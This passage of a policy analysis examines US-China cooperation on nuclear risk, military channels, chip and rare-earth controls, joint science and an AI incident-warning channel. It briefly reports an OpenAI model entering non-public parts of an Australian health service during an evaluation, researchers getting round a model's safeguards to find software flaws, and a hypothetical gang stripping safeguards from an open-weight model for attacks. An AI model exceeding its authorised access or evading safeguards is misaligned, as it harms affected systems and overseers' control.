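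Distrust therefore explains part of China's refusal, mainly its secrecy. But even if China were certain that the United States would keep its word, it would have little reason to accept a treaty that kept its forces inferior. The Soviet Union agreed to limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after it had largely caught up with the United States. If China follows that example, it will become readier to negotiate as its arsenal grows. McGuire's plan for AI assumes the opposite, that a rival will accept limits once it has fallen further behind. As China builds more warheads, its argument that its forces are too small to matter will also become less convincing. It had perhaps 200 to 300 warheads in 2020, and could no longer make that argument with more than 1,000.

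### What the three leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, held the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Their joint statement, as given in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. The leaders "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

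The declaration contains no limits on weapons, no date for the dialogue and no way to check compliance. Putin acknowledged that its goals were not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first issued the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

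China had consistently rejected three-way talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear arsenals, but it has now agreed in writing to discuss nuclear risks with both. That is still far from accepting limits. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association in Washington, told AP that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks on reducing arsenals.

Advance notice of missile launches would be a good subject for the dialogue. Moscow has had such an agreement with Washington since 1988 and with Beijing since 2009. China and the United States have no equivalent, though China's warning in 2024 shows that it is sometimes willing to give notice. An agreement would reveal little about hidden missiles and not require anyone to give up a warhead. If the three governments cannot agree even on this during 2027, the promised dialogue will probably have achieved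 very little.

### Why the channels close

The main breaks since 1999 had several different causes:

| Start | Occasion | What stopped | When contact resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade | China suspended military exchanges | Defence talks in January 2000 |
| April 2001 | Collision near Hainan | Washington restricted military exchanges | Maritime meeting after five months, senior defence talks after twenty |
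| October 2008 | Arms sale to Taiwan | China suspended military exchanges | Defence talks in February 2009 |
| January 2010 | Arms sale to Taiwan | China suspended military exchanges | Defence ministers met in October 2010 |
| September 2018 | American sanctions on a Chinese military department and its head | China recalled its navy chief from a visit and postponed staff talks | Senior talks in November 2018 |
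| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China cancelled three military channels and suspended five civilian ones | Leaders agreed to restore the military channels in November 2023 |
| July 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan | China suspended nuclear talks | Three leaders promised a dialogue in November 2026, without a date |
| November 2024 | Arms sale to Taiwan | China's defence minister refused a meeting | Defence ministers spoke in September 2025 |

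The record suggests that distrust is not the main reason cooperation stops. If it were, the channels that reveal the most should close first, and they should reopen only after one side has reason to think better of the other. But in August 2022 China cancelled meetings about avoiding collisions, even though these meetings reveal almost nothing, and it restored them fifteen months later with little sign that either government trusted the other more. American and Soviet naval officers distrusted each other at least as much, yet they kept meeting under their 1972 agreement after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

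A real conflict of interest over Taiwan explains the timing of the breaks better. China sees American weapons as the main obstacle to taking the island, and better communication would not change that. If this explanation is right, breaks should follow American support for Taiwan, as five of the eight did, and greater support should bring longer breaks. Relations between the two militaries have also been calmer while Trump has sounded more accommodating. According to Xinhua, he told Xi in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence.

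But larger American actions do not lead to larger breaks in military contact. In December 2025 Washington announced about US$11 billion of arms for Taiwan, one of the largest packages ever. China sanctioned American defence companies and held exercises around the island, but the maritime talks still took place in 2026. China had refused to meet Austin over a much smaller sale, of about US$2 billion, in October 2024. The dispute over Taiwan also gives both sides a reason to keep safety channels open, since a collision in the Taiwan Strait would be more dangerous than one almost anywhere else.

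A government that uses talks as a bargaining tool would publicly close the channels that the other side wants more than it does, keep the contacts it needs, and reopen the rest as part of a wider deal. China's suspension of talks in August 2022 fits this pattern well, because it included talks on climate change and drugs, which have nothing to do with Taiwan's defence but mattered a great deal to the Biden administration. The restoration also fits, because when Biden and Xi revived the military channels, China resumed cooperation against fentanyl and Washington removed a Chinese police laboratory from its trade blacklist.

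The tactic rarely seems to work, which weakens this explanation. The United States has kept selling weapons to Taiwan after every break. Beijing may hope to discourage larger steps, or it may want to show its own public that it has responded. Washington used the same tactic in 2001 and again in 2018, when it withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise in the Pacific.

Bargaining best explains which channels close, and they close most often over Taiwan. Distrust does more to explain why the agreements contain so little, with no inspections and no limits on forces. If this is right, better relations between officers would not prevent the next break. A channel is more likely to survive if losing it would also hurt Beijing, as losing Milley's call in 2020 would have. The next large arms sale to Taiwan will be a good test of whether China now values any of its military channels enough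 to keep it open.

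## Whether technology competition stops economic and scientific cooperation

Technology competition has damaged economic and scientific cooperation between China and the United States, but so far has not ended it. Legal trade in advanced AI chips has almost stopped, and many scientists have become wary of working with colleagues in the other country. The two governments still negotiate over tariffs while adding new controls, and researchers at American and Chinese institutions continue to write AI papers together. Controls on technology could interrupt trade and science more broadly, as arms sales to Taiwan have repeatedly interrupted military talks.

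### How a control can affect what it does not cover

American restrictions on chips may confirm Chinese suspicions about American proposals on other subjects, including AI safety. Beijing could also retaliate by suspending cooperation in an unrelated area, as it did when it suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

Controls can also damage cooperation more slowly, by separating people who used to work together and making lawful contact feel dangerous. Suppose a physicist values a joint paper with a Chinese colleague at 1 point and would lose 200 points from a criminal investigation, even one that cleared her. If the project carries a 1 per cent chance of an investigation, her expected loss is 2 points, which is more than the paper is worth to her. She drops the project, although it is legal and she would almost certainly not be investigated.

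If suspicion or retaliation mattered most, talks between the two governments should break off soon after each new control. Fear of investigation would instead gradually reduce joint research, mainly among the scientists with the most reason to be afraid.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences, which it would usually refuse, for sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. The department said China was using such chips to develop weapons and to watch its own people. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had said that in some technologies the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible", so Chinese officials could easily conclude that the controls were also meant to preserve that lead.

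The rules also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. This ended some working relationships within days. American engineers left Chinese chipmakers, and companies that make chipmaking tools called their staff home.

The US export limit on AI chips depended on both how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and kept selling chips that calculated just as fast. Washington closed this loophole in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange measure, and in December 2024 it restricted the specialised memory that AI chips need. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS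 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Trump repeatedly changed which chips Nvidia could sell to China. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and in July it allowed them again. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much faster H200 if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

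The two governments twice reached agreements within weeks of new technology restrictions, which suspicion or retaliation would not predict. Biden and Xi met in Bali five weeks after the October 2022 rules and agreed to resume the climate talks that Beijing had suspended over Taiwan. When Washington restricted memory chips on 2 December 2024, China responded the next day by banning sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three minerals used in electronics and weapons. Ten days later, the two governments renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation.

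### The chips that Beijing kept out

The United States allowed Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but few arrived. Washington cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or about 750,000 in total, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, an American trade official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Chinese customs officers were still blocking the chips on 19 September, according to Stan.

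Beijing made some exceptions in August, when it let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number of H200 chips under case-by-case licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Chinese technology companies badly wanted the chips, but Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews, which cited Reuters.

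Nvidia sold US$2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then announced on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's article of the same title (2026).

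American export controls cannot explain why 600,000 chips that Washington had approved were stuck in Hong Kong. The most likely explanation is that Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, even slower ones, so that the country's chip industry has customers. This weakens the complaint that the United States is holding China back by denying it chips. Beijing can answer that the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip, and that a country would be foolish to build an industry on chips its rival could cut off at any time. Washington's policy reversals on the H20 in 2025 give that answer some force. Because both governments now restrict this trade, lifting the American controls alone would not restore it.

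### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced a rule to limit Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in foreign data centres. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said it wanted to stop companies from using "remote computing arrangements" to get round the limits on chip shipments (BIS, 2026).

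Under the rule, sellers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster give the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity that Cottier and Bye estimated for Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

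Sellers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considered the risk that buyers there would pass chips on to others "higher-than-normal", according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

American politics explains the date of the chip export rule better than an apparent wish to send Xi a message. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier in a scandal involving a Chinese business associate, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), described the rule as "long-awaited" and also connected it with the scandal.

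Chinese officials may not find that explanation reassuring. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's proposal for incident warnings comes from a department that is also restricting Chinese companies. So far Beijing has protested but continued the talks, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead on the day the rule took effect. In October, China's commerce ministry had attacked American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets and, in the same statement, asked Washington to "make good use" of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua.

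### An export control on two AI models

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to specific AI models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and given a few trusted partners the less restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered it three days later to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known time the United States had applied export controls to a specific frontier model.

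Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both Fable and Mythos for everyone (Anthropic, 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable's safeguards and make it find software flaws. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

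The administration was worried about misuse by military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia, among others, but the order probably made little difference to Chinese companies, because Anthropic already refused to sell to them. It also withheld little that China didn't already have. When Anthropic tested other models with the method from Amazon's report, all of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but anyone with the report could repeat the test.

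The order caused more alarm among countries friendly to the United States. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. A measure prompted by rivalry can also disrupt research that doesn't involve the rival. Under this order, a Canadian or Indian engineer at Anthropic lost access along with everyone else.

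According to Morrison Foerster, the November chip rule also removed AI model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from the list of products under standing export control. The US government can still restrict a particular model by order, as it did in June, but companies now have less warning of which models it might choose.

### Rare earths as leverage

China has its own powerful export controls. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the small, strong magnets in electric cars, missiles and hard drives. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on almost every country, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May.

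The two governments agreed in Geneva on 12 May to cut their tariffs, which had risen above 100 per cent. The United States then complained that China was issuing licences too slowly, and restricted sales to China of jet-engine parts and chip-design software. The two sides agreed in London in June to undo these measures. American officials had long said that export controls were a matter of national security and not negotiable in trade talks, but they made an exception for the chip-design software because China had threatened production at American factories.

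The same thing happened on a larger scale that autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by a company already on it. On 9 October China added five more metals to its export controls. It also claimed the right to license goods made anywhere in the world if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. This closely resembled American controls on foreign chips made with American tools. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. On 30 October he and Xi met in South Korea, and both sides suspended their autumn measures for a year.

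China's April controls remained, and supply was still in dispute when the leaders met in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

China has usually responded to technology controls with technology or trade measures of its own. In these disputes it has withheld supplies as leverage but kept talks going, whereas in disputes over Taiwan it has suspended them. One reason may be that China can get technology controls lifted through trade talks, so it would hurt itself by walking out. By contrast, it has never been able to end American arms sales to Taiwan through talks.

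### Trade under the truce

The truce agreed in South Korea was first due to end on 10 November 2026 and now runs to 10 January 2027. Trade under it is much smaller than before, having fallen from about US$690 billion of goods in 2022 to about US$415 billion in 2025. More than half of the fall came in 2025, when American tariffs on Chinese goods briefly reached 145 per cent. The chip controls explain little of the fall, because Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan and hardly appear in these figures. Companies also moved some final assembly to countries such as Vietnam and Mexico, so some Chinese parts still reach American shops in products assembled there.

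In May 2026 the two governments agreed to create a Board of Trade, which Chinese officials call the trade council. At talks in September they agreed to cut tariffs on about US$30 billion of goods from each side, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026). Tariffs on about 90 per cent of these products should fall to the most-favoured-nation rate, which World Trade Organization members ordinarily charge each other. The board first met on 13 November to discuss how to carry out the cuts, and a working group on farm trade is due to follow. In mid-November the two sides were still choosing the products and looking for ones that raised no national-security concerns, according to BigGo Finance.

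Although the sums are equal, US$30 billion is roughly a tenth of what the United States bought from China in 2025 and more than a quarter of what China bought from the United States. A government that cared mainly about relative gains would argue over that difference, but neither seems to have let it delay the plan. Both leaders also have domestic reasons to want a deal. George Chen told Ng that farm sales could help Trump in agricultural states after the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections.

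The board can work because it leaves out the goods the two governments are competing over. It could make soybeans and toys cheaper for years without settling the disputes over chips or rare earths, and a serious quarrel over either could still bring the tariffs back. The first serious danger is in early 2027, because the truce expires about five weeks before foreign data centres need licences to keep serving large Chinese customers.

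### The science agreement

Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter signed an agreement on science and technology in January 1979. Government agencies used it to run joint projects on subjects such as earthquakes, influenza and crop pests. In the 1990s American and Chinese health officials followed about 250,000 pregnancies in China and showed that folic acid pills prevent severe birth defects. Many countries later added folic acid to flour.

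China and the United States renewed their science and technology agreement about every five years until 2023, when some members of Congress argued that it helped China's military. The Biden administration extended it twice, for six months each time, and then let it lapse in August 2024. On 13 December 2024 the two governments renewed it for five years but limited it to basic research, excluded sensitive technologies such as AI and semiconductors, and added terms on sharing data and keeping researchers safe.

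Technology competition caused this narrowing. But the agreement governs work between government agencies, and professors do not need it to write a paper together. Other rules affect professors more directly. In April 2025, for example, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped institutions in China from using its restricted databases of genetic and health information.

### Fewer joint papers, but not in AI

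The number of papers with authors in both countries grew for decades and then fell in 2021, according to figures that the publisher Elsevier compiled for the journal Nature from its Scopus database. A paper is usually counted as joint if it lists at least one institution in each country, so a single scientist with posts in both can produce a joint paper alone. In the same figures, the number of authors listing posts in both countries had fallen by more than 20 per cent in three years. Part of the fall in joint papers may therefore reflect scientists who gave up a second post, or stopped listing it, rather than teams that broke up.

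The fall in scientific cooperation began before the chip controls of October 2022, so they cannot have started it. The pandemic is one obvious cause, because China closed its borders. Another is the China Initiative, a US Department of Justice campaign against economic espionage that began in November 2018. Prosecutors charged several university scientists with hiding ties to China, and a number of the cases collapsed. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. The NIH also pressed universities to investigate scientists it suspected of concealing Chinese connections.

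Two studies help to separate these causes. Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues compared students' and scientists' careers before and after relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to take a doctorate in the United States, and more likely to choose another English-speaking country. The pandemic came later, so it cannot explain this change. Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied more than 100,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the NIH investigations began, scientists who had worked with collaborators in China became less productive than those who had worked with collaborators in other countries. The effect was greatest in fields with the most NIH money and the most Chinese collaboration, as would be expected if fear of investigation was responsible.

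Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. They found that 65 per cent were worried about collaborating with China, and 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research at all. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. American researchers also have reason to worry about Chinese law, because in 2023 China widened its anti-espionage law to cover any documents or data related to national security, without defining them.

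American and Chinese researchers still write AI papers together, although one would expect cooperation to drop most sharply in this field. Stanford University's AI Index found that the number of joint papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, though it grew only 2.1 per cent in the last of those years. Will Knight of Wired magazine counted the papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, that had authors at institutions in both countries. He found 134 out of 4,497 in 2024 and 141 out of 5,290 in 2025, a fall in share from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent.

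Three years of chip controls had not ended joint AI research. This evidence is limited, because one conference is a small sample and public papers don't show the work that leading companies keep secret. The controls restrict hardware, so a professor in California can still discuss a published algorithm with one in Shanghai. Scientists have responded more to the risk of an investigation than to a ban on selling chips. Governments therefore have some room to compete over hardware without losing the researchers who know each other's work, provided they say clearly what is legal.

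The longer-term risk is that fewer Chinese and American researchers will work together. Many joint papers begin with a Chinese student at an American university who later goes home, and the number of these students fell from about 372,000 in 2019–20 to about 266,000 in 2024–25.

### Do controls bring the other side to the table?

Defenders of controls can reply that these measures made some of the cooperation possible by giving governments something to exchange. The rare-earth disputes support this argument. Beijing's licences led Washington to lift its restrictions on chip-design software, and the clash of October 2025 led to the truce and then to the Board of Trade.

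But much of what each side gained was relief from a measure the other had just introduced. In South Korea, Washington suspended a rule it had announced a month earlier, and Beijing suspended one it had introduced three weeks earlier. The lower tariffs and the new board did more than undo recent measures, though a good part of the tariffs dated only from that spring.

The reply is weaker for the talks on AI. In the nineteen months after the export controls of October 2022, the only official talks on AI were the unproductive ones in Geneva. The talks of 2026 came after Trump had loosened the export rules on the H200 chip and after AI agents had begun attacking computers on their own. Pressure may have contributed, but the timing gives no particular reason to think so.

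Leverage also weakens as the other side finds alternatives. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in the only working rare-earth mine in the United States and guaranteed a minimum price for its output. China is making more of its own AI chips and rejecting American ones, so an offer to sell it H200s is now a less valuable concession.

A control is useful in bargaining only if the government that imposed it might lift it. Beijing has been willing to suspend its rare-earth rules in exchange for concessions. Many American supporters of chip controls want Washington never to trade them away, and the November rule was announced without any condition for ending it. Such a rule may slow China down, but it gives Chinese officials no reason to offer concessions to have it lifted.

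## What the government talks on AI have produced

Between November 2023 and November 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, opened a dialogue on AI and promised to warn each other of serious AI incidents, all while they were in dispute over chips and rare earths. None of these steps limits what either country may build. Their usefulness depends mostly on details that neither government has published.

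### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, at a summit on AI safety in Britain. The United States sent its commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and China sent a vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui. With 26 other countries and the European Union, they warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not, but they set no rules. The next day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release. China attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement.

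Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Biden and Xi agreed in California that their governments would talk about AI. The governments took six months to arrange a one-day meeting, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese team, which also included officials from the state planning commission.

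The two delegations differed in purpose as well as expertise. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology policy. Afterwards the White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side said it had objected sternly to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint text and held no second round before Biden left office. They found it easier to support each other's non-binding resolutions at the UN. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI that March, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one in July on helping developing countries use AI.

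Biden and Xi made the statement on nuclear weapons at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, after more than a year of negotiation. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The nuclear promise requires only that a human make the decision to launch. It does not cover AI in early warning, in choosing targets or in conventional weapons, and it provides no way to check compliance. If an AI system misread satellite data, told a president that 200 missiles were on their way and recommended immediate retaliation, the president could order a launch without breaking the promise. The two governments have not announced any further agreement on military AI, and the two sentences on nuclear weapons that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen do not repeat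 the promise.

### Beijing, May 2026

Two years after the Geneva talks, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing. According to The Wire China, American media reported that the planned topics were unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools by groups such as terrorists, though neither government confirmed this. When reporters on the flight home asked Trump what kind of guardrails he and Xi had discussed, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*.

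Only China announced a result on AI. On 19 May its foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), included 200 Boeing aircraft and the reopening of the Chinese market to more than 400 American beef plants, but did not mention AI. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed chip controls, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, by analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank.

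Beijing had a practical reason to want the dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor wrote that Chinese leaders feared American companies would build powerful hacking systems and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese telephone and transport networks exposed. Rules on crisis communication would help a country in that position even if it learned nothing about the systems themselves.

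### New York and Washington, September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang for the first session of the new talks on 20 September, at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said the talks had left out export controls on chips and chipmaking tools (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Before the meeting, Nikkei had reported that the Americans would also ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, but the later agreement did not mention laboratories.

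In its first account, a single sentence at the end of a report on trade, China said that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues" (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). The account did not mention Bessent's proposal, but Beijing accepted a version of it within six days.

The two governments published the results of Xi's state visit on 25 and 26 September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The two texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word on AI. In both, the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange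 views on risks and benefits". Neither commits the governments to share test results, adopt a standard or restrain a developer.

The texts differ in two small ways. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November, while the Chinese government said "in" November. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use the term. The difference in terms could matter if officials argue over whether an event qualifies for the channel. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an event could take "super intelligence" in its usual sense and say no such system was involved. "AI incidents", taken literally, would include a minor crash by a self-driving taxi.

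The governments also described the dialogue differently in the days that followed. China called it an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed it but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

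### The session due in November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

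Testing before release would add considerably to an exchange of views, but so far only the United States expects it. China's public summary did not include it, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November. Neither government had announced a date for the session by then.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which did not explain what the guardrails were. Trump said he and Xi were both very interested in superintelligence but had not discussed how to define it. In China's account, published by Xinhua, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety, but the account does not mention guardrails, a dialogue or an incident channel.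 On the same day, Trump spoke against global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Rejecting global rules is consistent with accepting an arrangement with China alone. But the agreement on "minimum guardrails" does not commit either government to anything until one of them publishes a text.

As of 5 December 2026, there is no known public record that the dialogue's November session took place. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, where Bessent was due to travel, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the session. They may also have postponed it. A deliberate break seems less likely, because China publicly announced and explained its suspensions of military talks in 2022 and nuclear talks in 2024.

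### How the incident channel would work

The incident channel is the most specific result of the talks, but it does not yet appear to be in operation. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two governments had agreed to establish.

China and the United States already belong to a warning system for nuclear accidents that shows what a warning channel needs. Governments drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986, within months of Chernobyl. If an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and endanger another country, the member must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency the time, place and nature of the accident. Each member names a contact point that is always available. Members also promise to answer requests for more information promptly, as far as they reasonably can.

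The AI channel has no published equivalent for any of this, including a definition of an incident. Bessent's September proposal covered AI incidents that amount to national security events, whoever caused them. By November, according to EconoTimes, he was describing a serious incident involving a government's own "SI models". If criminals used a Chinese model to attack an American power station, the September version would clearly cover the attack, but under the November version Beijing might say that it was not responsible for a model anyone could download.

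An accident in June 2026 shows how hard it is to set the threshold for reporting. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's records. If the service had belonged to China's health ministry, Washington might have seen a minor error by a private company, while Beijing might have seen an American AI system inside a government network. A channel that covers only disasters would miss such a case, but one that covers every unauthorised login would carry so many messages that officials might stop reading them.

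Another gap is that the officials who negotiated the channel mostly deal with trade and finance, while companies and cyber-defence agencies would usually see an incident first. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious network incidents to the authorities within an hour. An American law of 2022 calls for reports within 72 hours. Waiting for these reports could make the channel slow even if officials answered the telephone at once. The developer of an open-weight model might never learn of an incident, because users run such models on their own machines.

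Bessent has promised swift warnings, without giving a time limit. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what kind of notice each side would owe the other. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argued that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond to a warning, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

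Better wording alone would not be enough. When Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets, they also set up a hotline for cybercrime cases and promised timely answers to requests for help, which is more than the 2026 texts contain. But the regular meetings behind the hotline lapsed after 2017 as relations worsened.

### A criminal attack that looks like a rival's

Suppose a gang based in neither China nor the United States wants ransom money, so it downloads a Chinese open-weight model, removes the safeguards and runs it on rented servers in Virginia. Its AI agents break into the computers of an American port operator and a Chinese gas company. American investigators find a Chinese model, with some of its traffic passing through hacked routers in Guangdong. Chinese investigators trace the attack on the gas company to an American data centre.

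Each government would have good reason to suspect the other. According to CSIS, strong evidence has emerged since 2023 that Chinese state hackers broke into American energy and water networks, apparently preparing to disrupt them in a conflict. After the May summit, Trump said Xi had brought up American attacks on China, and added, "what they do, we do too."

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Beijing ordered the attack, and asks about it over the channel. If an innocent government would deny it 95 per cent of the time and a guilty one 90 per cent of the time, a denial lowers Washington's estimate only to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.38), or about 59 per cent. A channel that carried only assurances would therefore hardly help Washington judge whether Beijing was responsible.

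Suppose Beijing sends evidence that the gas company suffered the same attack: the times, the server addresses, a copy of the malicious program and the ransom note. If an innocent government would send this 60 per cent of the time and a guilty one could produce it only 5 per cent of the time, Washington's estimate of the chance that Beijing is guilty falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.24), or about 11 per cent. American police would also learn from the evidence which servers in Virginia to shut down, and doing so would stop the attack on both companies.

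The result depends on how hard the evidence is to fake. A state could attack one of its own companies as cover. If Washington thought a guilty government would do this 30 per cent of the time, its estimate of the probability that Beijing was guilty would fall only to 43 per cent. Evidence would be more convincing if Beijing sent it before Washington had noticed anything, because a guilty government would have little reason to draw attention to its own attack.

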